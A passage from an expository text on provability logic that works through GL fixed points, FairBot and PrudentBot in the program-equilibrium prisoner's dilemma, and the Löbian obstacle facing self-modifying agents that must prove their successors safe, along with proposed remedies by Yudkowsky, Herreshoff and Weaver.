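Japaridze and de Jongh (1998), in *The Logic of Provability*, point out that the theorem also implies that applying the diagonal lemma to purely modal formulas doesn't produce sentences with essentially new properties. This is one reason interesting self-referential sentences often compare the order of proofs, as Rosser's does. *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (2019) cites Franco Montagna's result that the theorem fails for the natural extension of GL to formulas with quantifiers.

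### Evaluating p on a chain of worlds

Suppose first that p is the only letter in the equation. In our earlier models of GL, □ referred to the worlds above, but here it is easier to have it refer to the worlds below. We number the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, and count □A as true at a world if A is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every □A is true there, even □⊥.

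We require p ↔ A(p) to hold at every world. Since p occurs only inside boxes, the value of A(p) at a world depends only on the values of p at lower worlds. We can therefore work out p at world 0, then at world 1, and so on. The calculation for p ↔ ¬□p is as follows.

| World | □p | ¬□p, and therefore p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | true |

At world 0, □p is automatically true, so p is false. At world 1, □p is false because p is false at world 0, so p is true. World 0 is also below every later world, so □p is false and p is true at those worlds too.

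The solution is a formula without p that has the same truth values as p. The formula □⊥ is true only at world 0, □□⊥ is true only at worlds 0 and 1, and in general □ⁿ⊥ is true at exactly the worlds numbered below n. Since p is false only at world 0, the solution is ¬□⊥. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true only at world n, so we can combine formulas of this kind to describe any pattern of truth values that is eventually constant.

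For p ↔ □p, □p is true at world 0, so p is true there. Then □p is true at world 1, so p is true there too, and the same holds at every later world. The solution is ⊤, a trivial truth such as 0 = 0, which agrees with Löb's answer to Henkin.

For p ↔ □¬p, p is again true at world 0. Since ¬p is therefore false at world 0, □¬p is false at every later world, and so is p. Thus p is true only at world 0, so the solution is □⊥.

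The pattern always stops changing eventually, because a box that is false at some world is false at all higher ones, so each box changes at most once. If no box changes between two neighbouring worlds, none will change later, because each further step repeats the same calculation. An equation with k boxes therefore needs only worlds 0 to k. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* uses this limit to stop the calculation.

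A longer example is p ↔ (¬□p ∧ □□p), where p is equivalent to the claim that p is unprovable but provably provable. At world 0, □p is true, so p is false. At world 1, □p is false, but □□p is true because □p is true at world 0, so p is true. From world 2 on, □□p is false, so p is false. Since p is true only at world 1, the solution is □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥, which means that PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

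A single chain is enough here, even though models of GL can branch. We can number each world of a finite model by the length of the longest path leading up from it. The worlds above a world numbered n then have exactly the numbers smaller than n. When p is the only letter, p has the same value at every world with a given number as it has at that number on the chain.

### Provable, true but unprovable, or false

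Assume that everything PA proves is true. We can then read the status of a solution from its values:

- PA proves it if it is true at every world, because GL then proves it.
- PA refutes it if it is false at every world.
- It is true if it is true from some world on.

The last rule holds because every □ⁿ⊥ is actually false. PA is consistent, doesn't prove that it is inconsistent, and so on. On the chain, □ⁿ⊥ is false from world n on, so the high-numbered worlds match the facts, unlike world 0, where □⊥ is true.

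| Equation | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 onwards | Solution | Status in PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | ⊤ | provable |
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ | true but unprovable |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ | false but not refutable |
| p ↔ (¬□p ∧ □□p) | false | true | false | □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥ | false but not refutable |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | false | false | false | ⊥ | refutable |

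The last equation describes a sentence that asserts its own consistency with PA. PA refutes this sentence by Löb's theorem, because the sentence's negation is provably equivalent to the provability of that negation.

The calculation is reliable only if the proof predicate satisfies the conditions behind GL. For Feferman's predicate, which does not satisfy D3, PA proves ¬□⊥ but not the Gödel sentence, so the second row is wrong for that predicate.

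### Equations with other letters

If A(p) contains another letter q, worlds with the same number can differ about q, and a single chain is no longer enough. Arbital describes a method that uses substitution instead. When p occurs in only one outermost box, there are two steps:

1. Replace that box and its contents with ⊤. Call the result C.
2. Substitute C for p in the original formula.

For p ↔ ¬□(q → p), step 1 gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥. Step 2 gives ¬□(q → ⊥), or ¬□¬q. If there are several such boxes, we remove them one at a time.

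The earlier picture, in which □ refers to the worlds above, shows why this works. Let the box be □D(p). If □D(p) is true at a world, it is also true at every world above, so p has the same value as C at all of these worlds, and replacing p with C inside the box changes nothing. If □D(p) is false at a world, then there is a world above it where D(p) is false but is true at every world further up. □D(p) is true at that higher world, so p and C agree there and at every world further up. D(C) is therefore also false at the higher world, so □D(C), like □D(p), is false at the original world.

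The method also gives an explicit form for the sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem, which satisfies ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Replacing □ψ with ⊤ in □ψ → φ gives ⊤ → φ, which is equivalent to φ. Substituting φ for ψ in □ψ → φ then gives □φ → φ, so ψ is provably equivalent to the hypothesis of Löb's theorem.

### FairBot

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against any program whose code differs even trivially from its own. If each program simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes.

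Barasz and colleagues study programs that search for proofs instead. Their FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects:

"FairBot cooperates with X" ↔ □("X cooperates with FairBot").

The search here has no length limit. A program that could actually run would need one, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem would then apply in place of the ordinary one.

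Let p be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot cooperates exactly when it proves that its opponent cooperates, so p ↔ □p. Hence p is provable and FairBot cooperates with its copy, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. Whether the copies cooperate or defect depends on their rule for acting. If a program instead defects exactly when it proves that its opponent defects, its equation against a copy is p ↔ ¬□¬p, and both copies defect by the last row of the table.

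The argument also works for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A and □A → B | definition of FairBot |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | D1 and D2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, which uses D1, D2 and D3 |

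Barasz and colleagues label line 3 a tautology, but propositional logic alone doesn't give it.

If the predicate violates the derivability conditions, cooperation can fail. Suppose FairBot ignores any proof of one particular sentence, "this program cooperates with its copy". It then defects against its copy, and PA can prove this. Since the ignored sentence is refutable, the modified search still accepts exactly the theorems of PA. But its predicate has the same form as Henkin's, "x ≠ t and Pr(x)", where t names the ignored sentence, and it violates D2.

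Now let FairBot play DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA refutes "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot", so by D1 and D2 we can replace that sentence with ⊥ inside the box:

"FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" ↔ □⊥.

Since PA is consistent, □⊥ is false and FairBot defects. PA + Con(PA) can prove that FairBot defects, but PA alone can't, because that would amount to proving Con(PA).

More generally, if PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent therefore can't do better against FairBot than mutual cooperation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) observes that a pair of FairBots is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by switching to another program.

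### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although it would do better by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates with X if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA + Con(PA) proves that X defects against DefectBot.

We can write the second condition with PA's box as □(¬□⊥ → "X defects against DefectBot"). When X is FairBot, "X defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so the condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is provable. Only the first condition is left, and the two programs cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots. The same calculation shows that PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself.

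When X is CooperateBot, the first condition holds, but the second becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. This formula is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false at all later worlds, so PrudentBot defects.

The extra axiom Con(PA) is essential. If the second condition used PA alone, it would become □¬□⊥ against FairBot, which is equivalent to □⊥. Let a be "PrudentBot cooperates" and b be "FairBot cooperates" in this match. We then have two equations, a ↔ (□b ∧ □⊥) and b ↔ □a, and can solve them together on one chain:

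| World | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | false | false |

Both values stay false after that, so both programs defect.

PrudentBot also needs a test against a third program. Suppose that a program X decides only by what PA proves about its opponent's action towards X, and that PA proves X cooperates with FairBot. By D1, PA proves that this is provable, so it proves that FairBot cooperates with X. CooperateBot also provably cooperates with X, so X must treat the two opponents alike and cooperate with both.

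Barasz and colleagues call the perfect exchange of source code artificial, and note that even the versions with bounded searches might take intractably long to run. They don't conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas.

### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to apply the theorem when p occurs outside a box. The equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and every sentence solves p ↔ p. Programs that respond directly to each other's actions have the same problem. If each does whatever the other does, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection fit the rules. If one copies its opponent and the other does the opposite, no outcome fits. However, *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) cites Albert Visser's result that a solution still exists if every unboxed p occurs positively, which roughly means that it is not negated. The solution may not be unique, as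 p ↔ p shows.

Another mistake is to use one box for several theories. ZFC proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every arithmetical sentence φ. If we wrote this as □φ → φ and took □ to mean provability in ZFC, Löb's theorem would seem to show that ZFC proves every such φ. Rautenberg therefore adds a theory's name to its box when that theory isn't the one under discussion. We need only one box for PrudentBot because PA + Con(PA) adds a single axiom to PA, which we can write as a premise inside PA's box. In general, two theories need two boxes, and Japaridze and de Jongh report that the laws connecting the boxes depend on the pair of theories.

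Another easy mistake is to read □p as p. The Gödel equation then becomes the contradiction p ↔ ¬p, and the Henkin equation becomes the uninformative p ↔ p. The mistake is harder to notice with FairBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Concluding that the opponent cooperates whenever FairBot does requires □q → q, where q is "the opponent cooperates", and PA can't prove that for every opponent. For DefectBot, □q → q is equivalent to Con(PA).

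## Modelling an agent that trusts its own proofs

Unlike FairBot, which acts on proofs about another program's move, the agent in this section acts on proofs about the consequences of its own actions. It can hand its work over to a successor that follows the same rule, but it must first prove that the successor's proofs are reliable, which leads to □φ → φ.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty for an AI system that rewrites itself many times in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). "Tiling" means that a property such as safety carries over from each version to the next. Proofs are attractive here because small risks add up. If each of a billion rewrites had a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious error, we would expect about a thousand errors.

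### From approval to □φ → φ

The agent takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor to operate the gates of a dam. Whenever someone proposes an action b, the successor will search for a proof in T of the sentence φ, "b is safe", and will take b if it finds one. Building the successor is also an action, so the agent needs a proof in T that building it is safe.

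1. T can describe the successor's program, so T proves "the successor takes b" ↔ □φ.
2. The successor is safe only if every action it takes is safe. So for every b that someone might propose, T has to prove "if the successor takes b, then b is safe".
3. By step 1, this is equivalent to □φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ.

The agent can therefore approve the successor only if T already proves that *every* action anyone might propose is safe, a difficulty called the *Löbian obstacle*. But the successor was meant to sort the safe proposals from the unsafe ones. If T is sound, a single unsafe proposal blocks approval, even though the successor would never act on it.

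Suppose b is "open all the gates at once", which would flood a village, and T proves that b is unsafe. Then, as with 2 + 2 = 5 in PA, □φ → φ is equivalent to Con(T), so to rule out the flood the agent would have to prove that T is consistent. But T has models in which Con(T) fails, and in these the successor finds a proof of φ whose code is larger than every ordinary number and opens the gates. No real successor would do this, but T can't prove that none would.

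The derivation uses both directions of step 1. If the successor's program had no command for opening all the gates, T could prove, without using any facts about the successor's proofs, that the successor never opens them all. The obstacle appears when the agent knows only that each of the successor's choices will be backed by a proof.

The same problem arises if the successor is the same agent a day later, because the plan "tomorrow, do whatever I have proved safe by then" requires the same implications. Limiting the length of the proof search doesn't help much, because T's proofs of □_k φ → φ are long for large k unless φ is a theorem.

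The next table lists what T can prove about itself when □ is reasonable.

| Sentence | Meaning for the agent | When T proves it |
|---|---|---|
| □φ → □□φ | if it can prove φ, it can prove that it can | always |
| □φ → φ | if it can prove φ, then φ is true | only if T proves φ |
| Con(T) | it can't prove a contradiction | never, if T is consistent |
| Con(T) → ¬□Con(T) | if it is consistent, it can't prove so | always |

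The agent can thus reason correctly about which proofs exist and about the limits of its own reasoning. The only step it lacks is inferring that a statement is true from the fact that a proof of it exists.

### Starting from a stronger theory

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound, as ZFC does for PA. So the obvious remedy is to give the first agent a strong theory and each successor a slightly weaker one. Let T₀ be PA. T₁ is PA together with every sentence of the form "if PA proves φ, then φ". T₂ is T₁ together with every sentence of the form "if T₁ proves φ, then φ", and T₃ is built from T₂ in the same way. If PA is sound, then so are all four theories.

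| Agent's theory | Theories it asserts to be sound | Strongest successor it can approve | Handovers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₃ | T₂, T₁ and PA | one using T₂ | 3 |
| T₂ | T₁ and PA | one using T₁ | 2 |
| T₁ | PA | one using PA | 1 |
| PA | none | none that uses all of PA | 0 |

The first agent's approval also covers the later handovers. When the second agent proves in T₂ that it is safe to build the third, the first agent can rely on that proof, because T₃ contains "if T₂ proves φ, then φ", including when φ says that building the third agent is safe.

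After three handovers, the agent uses PA and can't approve a copy of itself. It could still approve a successor that uses only a finite part of PA's axioms, since PA proves each such part sound, but the successors would then start to lose theorems of ordinary arithmetic. The earlier handovers also lost theorems, such as the consistency of T₂, which T₃ proves and T₂ doesn't.

Starting at a higher level only delays when the agent runs out of levels. With one handover a day, an agent that starts a thousand levels above PA runs out in less than three years. We could also combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … into one. An agent using the combined theory can approve a successor at any finite level, but it has to pick one. If it picks level 5,000, only 5,000 more handovers can follow.

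### Letting provability license an action

We could instead leave T alone and change the rule for acting. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine M that may perform some action once it has proved a sentence A. M builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M can conclude □A from this report, but not A. It has to ask for the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem can arise without an assistant. If □A has a short proof but every proof of A is astronomically long, M can know that A is provable without ever being able to write down a proof.

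Both cases are easy to fix by letting □A license whatever A licenses. But Weaver gives two more where this isn't enough.

In the first, the condition for acting is "A(n) holds for every n". M may prove that each instance A(0), A(1), A(2), … is provable but be unable to prove the general statement, or even that the general statement is provable. Artemov's series of sentences "n is not a proof of 0 = 1" is an example, with Con(T) as the general statement. T proves that every sentence in the series is provable, but a Σ1-sound T proves neither Con(T) nor □Con(T). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some theory might always allow the step from the instances to the general statement. This example shows that no consistent theory can do so if it contains PA and has a decidable list of axioms.

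In the second case, M proves A ∨ □A. Each half would license the action, so the disjunction should too, but M may be unable to prove either half. The Gödel sentence G is an example. T proves G ∨ □G because G is equivalent to ¬□G, but if T is Σ1-sound, it proves none of G, □G, □□G and so on.

Accepting as a licence any sentence that turns into A when we delete its boxes would be too permissive. PA proves □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1), which is the second incompleteness theorem. Deleting the boxes gives Con(PA) → 0 = 1, which is false. Weaver concludes that we need a principled way to extend the list of licences, and he proposes one based on a broader notion of assertibility.

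A commenter on the *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, an introduction to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, suggested asking the agent to prove only that its successor acts on proofs in T and never builds a further successor without the same restrictions. The commenter noted that no later version could then improve its logic, and asked whether this drawback was too severe.

The first half of the suggestion is easy to carry out, because it concerns the successor's program and not the truth of what the successor proves. The second half depends on how the successor checks a new program before building it. If it looks for a proof in T that the program has the restrictions, the original agent faces the same obstacle as before, since it must again infer that a statement is true from the fact that T proves it. If the successor instead compares the new program with an approved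 one, symbol by symbol, the original agent can prove that the comparison works. So the suggestion seems to succeed for exact copies. Even then, the agent has shown only that all later actions will be *provably* safe. People who trust T can conclude for themselves that the actions will be safe, and for some purposes that may be enough.

### Smullyan's reasoners

So far, "the agent believes φ" has meant that T proves φ, and the standard predicate satisfies the three conditions. For a belief operator in general, the conditions are assumptions about introspection, and we can add them one at a time to see what follows. The logician Raymond Smullyan does this in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, where he writes Bp for "the reasoner believes p, or will at some time" and sorts reasoners into types.

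| Type | What the type adds | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | believes every tautology; if it believes p and p→q, it believes q | propositional logic in T |
| 2 | believes (Bp ∧ B(p→q)) → Bq | D2 |
| 3 | if it believes p, it believes Bp | D1 |
| 4 | believes Bp → BBp | D3 |

Each type includes the ones before it. Smullyan admits that even type 1 is highly idealised, because there are infinitely many tautologies and believing them all requires something like immortality. Type 4 is a natural place to stop, because a type 4 reasoner already believes that it meets all the conditions that define type 4, so a fifth type that "knows it is of type 4" would add nothing.

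The self-referential sentence comes from an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native says to the reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Let k be the proposition that the native is a knight. A reasoner who accepts the island's rules then believes k ↔ ¬Bk, which has the form of the Gödel equation.

Smullyan calls a reasoner *conceited* if it believes every instance of the reflection schema, Bp → p. A conceited reasoner on the island argues as follows: "If I believe k, then k is true, because I am never wrong. But if I believe k, then k is false, because the native said I would never believe it. So I will never believe k. That is what he said, so he is a knight." The reasoner then believes both k and ¬Bk. Smullyan calls a reasoner *peculiar* if it believes a sentence and also believes that it doesn't believe it. He doubts that a person could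 be in this state, but it isn't a logical contradiction.

This argument needs only type 1, so a reasoner with no introspection at all already pays for its conceit by acquiring a false belief. With more introspection, weaker forms of self-confidence become harmful and the damage gets worse:

| Type | Belief about itself | Result on the island |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I am always accurate" | becomes peculiar |
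| 1* | "I am never peculiar" | becomes peculiar |
| 3 | "I am never peculiar" | becomes inconsistent |
| 4 | "I am consistent" | becomes inconsistent |

A reasoner of type 1*, which lies between types 1 and 3, believes Bp→Bq whenever it believes p→q. The row for type 3 follows from the one above it because a peculiar reasoner believes k and ¬Bk, and if it is of type 3, it also believes Bk. The last row is the second incompleteness theorem. It requires a reasoner of type 4 because the reasoner must work out in advance that believing k would make it inconsistent.

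Smullyan distinguishes being accurate from believing oneself accurate. If a reasoner of type 1 is never wrong and the rules of the island hold, then we can prove that the native is a knight. The reasoner can't use our proof, because it assumes that the reasoner is never wrong. A sound theory T is in the same position with respect to G.

A visitor who hears such a remark can refuse to believe the rules of the island, which Smullyan recommends as the wisest course. T must include the corresponding equivalence, G ↔ ¬□G, because the diagonal lemma makes it a theorem. An agent might avoid the obstacle if its beliefs included no sentence of this kind, but that is hard to arrange for an agent that can do arithmetic and read its own program.

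### Should belief satisfy the conditions?

The usual modal logics of knowledge and belief were not designed with such sentences in mind. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, checks what happens when we add them. Three logics matter most here:

- **S5**, the most common logic of knowledge, in which whatever is known is true and an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't.
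- **S4**, which Jaakko Hintikka used for knowledge. It keeps the truth axiom but requires only that an agent that knows something knows that it does.
- **KD45**, the standard logic of belief, in which beliefs may be false but never contradict each other, and the agent is always right about what it believes and doesn't believe.

S4, S5 and KD45 all satisfy the counterparts of D1, D2 and D3, so adding self-referential sentences yields Löb's theorem in each. S4 and S5 also contain □φ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem the agent knows everything, including contradictions. KD45 contains ¬□⊥, so the agent believes that it is consistent and, by the same theorem, is inconsistent, as in Smullyan's last row.

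Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop D3, often called positive introspection in this setting, because he thinks a realistic agent doesn't always know whether it knows something. This works for belief, since Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2 and PA proves the corresponding consistency statement. An agent can therefore satisfy both conditions and have self-referential sentences while being confident in its own consistency.

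For knowledge, dropping D3 is not enough. Ahrenbach keeps the truth axiom □φ → φ and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. These two alone lead to a contradiction if some sentence is equivalent to "the agent doesn't know this sentence", by the same argument that showed no provability predicate satisfies □A → A for every A. Ahrenbach shows that his logic doesn't prove Löb's theorem, but his countermodel contains a world whose only accessible world is itself, and no sentence can be equivalent there to the claim that the agent doesn't know it.

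We can keep the truth axiom if we give up the rule that the agent knows every theorem, as Solovay's logic S does. Everything T proves is then true, but T doesn't prove this, so the agent is again accurate without knowing it.

The problem predates the discussion about AI. Richard Montague showed that treating necessity or knowledge as a *predicate* of sentences easily leads to contradiction, and many researchers switched to modal operators in the hope of avoiding this. Perlis (1986), in *Self-Reference, Knowledge, Belief, and Modality*, argued that operators are no safer once the language allows self-reference, and that remedies exist for both. Writing □ in place of Pr does not by itself prevent contradiction. GL is consistent because it leaves out □φ → φ.

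An agent or institution that does satisfy all three conditions also risks endorsing a claim only because endorsing it would make it true. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) treats "the policy accepts φ" as a provability predicate for a policy that decides which claims to endorse. Suppose the policy covers public warnings, and φ is "there will be a run on this bank". An official warning would cause the run, so the policy accepts "if we endorse φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem it then endorses φ, even though the bank was sound. Someone could construct such a claim on purpose.

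The warning would turn out to be true, so the policy has made no mistake by its own standard. But it endorses a harmful claim merely because the endorsement would make the claim true. The same argument leads two FairBots to cooperate, which is a better outcome. The argument applies only if acceptance satisfies the derivability conditions, which is a strong assumption for a human institution. D1 alone requires that whenever the policy accepts a claim, it also accepts that it accepts the claim.

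### Is the obstacle real?

People rely on their own reasoning and delegate tasks to others every day without proving that the reasoning involved is sound. The online essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the model. It accepts Löb's theorem but disputes what the theorem implies for agents.

According to the essay, soundness depends on what an agent's symbols refer to, and formal derivation can't settle that. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reason flawlessly from its own rules, but it will still draw false conclusions about real games. The author sees a version of Hume's problem of induction here: logic alone can't guarantee that our way of reasoning will fit the world. Every agent therefore needs a belief, held outside its logic L, that proofs in L are reliable. The agent starts out less than certain of this belief, tests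 it against experience and revises it when it fails. An agent with this belief can accept a proof in L from any source, including a successor with more computing power.

A commenter replied that this only produces a stronger system, L′, which is L together with "L is sound". An agent using L′ can trust agents that use L, but it can't trust agents that share its additional belief, so it can't trust itself. The essay had claimed that adding such a belief to the logic as an axiom would make the logic inconsistent. The commenter pointed out that this depends on the axiom. Adding "L is sound" doesn't cause inconsistency if L is in fact sound, but adding "this whole system, including this axiom, is sound" does. L and L′ correspond to PA and T₁ in the chain, with one handover between them.

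The author answered that the successor doesn't need the additional belief, because the agent accepts only its proofs in L. That fits an assistant that only finds and reports proofs. But the successor at the dam has to act on its proofs, and may have to approve successors of its own. If it is a copy of the agent, it will do that using proofs in L′, which the agent has no grounds for trusting.

They also disagreed about whether the belief can be stated formally. The author argued that L can't describe the link between its own formulas and the world. The commenter agreed, since this is Tarski's theorem, but added that a stronger logic can describe it for L, which again moves us up one level.

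The commenter's most effective question was what the new agent would do differently. The author said that its reasoning stays the same and that we only stop requiring it to prove its own soundness. But then it is the same agent as before, and it still won't build the successor. The commenter compared this to solving the problem by forgetting Löb's theorem.

I find the reply convincing for agents of the kind described here. If a belief has no effect on the agent's decisions, it can't lead the agent to approve anything. If it does have an effect, we can include it in the theory the agent uses to make decisions, and Löb's theorem applies as long as that theory has a decidable list of axioms and a reasonable provability predicate. The essay still gives *us* a good reason not to distrust an agent merely because it can't prove itself sound.

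Its remark about testing beliefs may be more promising. A belief that the agent holds with less than certainty and can withdraw is not a theorem, so the argument above doesn't cover it. Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, agrees that Löb's theorem caused serious trouble for agents that must prove their actions acceptable. He credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But Armstrong had not shown that such agents do pass their properties on to their successors.

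## Changing the assumptions to allow more self-trust

The Löbian obstacle depends on several assumptions: the agent's theory has a place in a chain with a bottom, belief satisfies the three conditions, the theory includes ordinary arithmetic, and the agent acts only on proofs. Each proposal below drops one of these assumptions but introduces a drawback elsewhere.

### Sequences of theories without a bottom

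The chain T₃, T₂, T₁, PA ended after three handovers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two ways to continue the handovers forever without any agent's theory falling below a fixed level. Both keep the standard proof predicate and its three derivability conditions.

For the first, we want theories U₀, U₁, U₂, … that all contain PA, each proving that the next is consistent. Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough to trust U₁'s proofs of claims such as "the village never floods", provided a computation can check whether the village floods on any given day. If U₁ proved this claim and the village flooded on day 50, U₁ would also prove that it flooded on day 50, and would be inconsistent. By provable Σ1-completeness, this argument can be formalized in U₀.

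However, PA must not be able to prove that the sequence goes on forever, with each Uₙ proving that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. Suppose it could, and let V be PA with the extra axiom "some Uₙ is consistent". We argue in V and take a consistent Uₙ. It contains PA and proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves all of V's axioms. Since Uₙ is consistent, V is consistent. V therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent, which means PA proves that every Uₙ is inconsistent.

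The way out is a premise that PA can check for each number but can't prove for all of them. Let c(n) be "no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC", and let Uₙ be PA with the axiom

if c(n), then Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The diagonal lemma lets us define all these theories at once. If ZFC is consistent, then for each actual n, PA proves c(n) by computation, so Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.

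To show that the theories are consistent, we argue in ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). Let m be the smallest code of a contradiction in ZFC. Then c(m) is false, so the extra axiom of U_m is trivially true and U_m is sound. The extra axiom of U_(m−1) is therefore true as well, and we can continue down to U₀. So ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves that U₀ is consistent. If U₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that too, and ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) would be inconsistent, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. The same argument works for every Uₙ. Since they are all consistent, their extra axioms are true, so they are all sound.

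The agents' confidence thus rests, oddly, on the fact that their theories can't rule out models where the sequence does have a last useful member. In such a model, everything follows by counting down from that member.

The construction also fails for goals that an agent has to *achieve*, such as "the dam will be repaired one day". This is a Σ1 claim, so we would have to replace "consistent" with "Σ1-sound" in the axiom. The new theories are still consistent, but they prove something false. Suppose that ZFC is consistent and that some Uₙ in the new sequence does not prove ¬Con(ZFC). Then Uₙ + Con(ZFC) is consistent. It proves that Uₙ₊₁ is Σ1-sound, and therefore that Uₙ₊₁ does not prove the false Σ1 sentence ¬Con(ZFC). So Uₙ + Con(ZFC) proves both suppositions. PA with these two suppositions as axioms would therefore prove its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. Hence, if ZFC is consistent,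 every Uₙ proves the false sentence ¬Con(ZFC).

### One theory with an unspecified number

The second construction uses the same theory for every agent. We add a constant κ to PA, standing for a number we don't specify, and for every formula φ the axiom

if κ > 0 and this theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Löb's theorem would apply if the axiom's conclusion were φ(κ), but its conclusion is only φ(κ − 1). The theorems hold for every value of κ, by induction. When κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. If all theorems hold when κ is 5, for example, then the new axioms hold when κ is 6, because they require only that whatever the theory proves about κ is true of 5.

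Now let the agent at the dam take an action if it proves that the action leads to no flood for κ days, counting from today. Tomorrow's successor will use the same theory and the same rule. The agent can approve it as follows:

1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the successor will act only on a proof that there will be no flood for κ days from tomorrow.
3. By the new axiom, there will be no flood for κ − 1 days from tomorrow.
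4. If today is safe as well, there will be no flood for κ days from today.

The drawback is that the agent never proves that the village will never flood. It can't even assume κ > 0, because the case φ = ⊥ would then give it a proof of its own consistency. Reasoning from outside the theory, we can see that the agent still rejects a plan that floods the village on day 1,000. The plan is unsafe when κ is 1,000, so the theory doesn't prove it safe for κ days. But this reasoning relies on the theorems holding for every κ, which the agent can't prove. The approach also works only for goals that can be divided into days.

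Weaver calls the two constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor", and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless we change the problem.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver's own proposal changes what the agent concludes from a proof. He adds a predicate to the language, which we write △φ and read "φ is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect justification for φ. Its axioms let △ pass through "and", "or" and "for all" in both directions, and through "there is" and "if … then" in one direction. The most important one is *capture*:

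φ → △φ.

The system does not include the reverse, △φ → φ. Since △ satisfies all three derivability conditions, Löb's theorem applies to it, and adding the reverse would make the system inconsistent. Weaver also gives up the law of excluded middle for formulas that contain △. A sentence L equivalent to ¬△L shows why. If L holds, then △L holds by capture, which contradicts L. This proves ¬L, and △¬L follows by capture. If we could also assume that △L is either true or false, we would get △⊥ in both cases. If △L holds, combining it with △¬L gives △⊥. If ¬△L holds, then so does L, which contradicts ¬L, and anything follows, including △⊥.

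One last axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The system then proves, as a single sentence, that every theorem of the system is assertible. The proof goes through a derivation line by line, using the facts that the axioms are assertible and that if φ and φ→ψ are assertible, so is ψ. We would like to prove soundness the same way. The argument works for assertibility because △, unlike truth, applies to sentences about itself.

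The system even proves △Con, where Con is its own consistency statement. As before, it proves that every sentence "n is not a proof of 0 = 1" is provable, and hence assertible. The axiom for "for all" then gives △Con, a step that wasn't available for □.

Letting an agent treat △A as justifying anything that A would justify resolves the two cases that the simpler remedy did not. When M has proved A ∨ □A, it can derive △A from either disjunct. When M has proved that every instance A(n) is provable, it can derive △∀n A(n).

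To let an agent approve a successor that acts by itself, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent may act if it proves that the action implies △△…△G, the goal G preceded by κ₁ boxes, where each box △ means "it is assertible that". The second agent needs κ₂ boxes, one fewer. When the second agent acts, it has a proof that its action implies G with κ₂ boxes. That implication is assertible because it is provable, and "the second agent acts" is assertible by capture. G with κ₂ boxes is therefore assertible, which adds one more box and gives the κ₁ boxes the first agent needs.

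No sequence of natural numbers can decrease forever, but any single proof uses only finitely many of the constants. If a proof uses three of them, we can interpret them as 2, 1 and 0, so the axioms don't lead to a contradiction.

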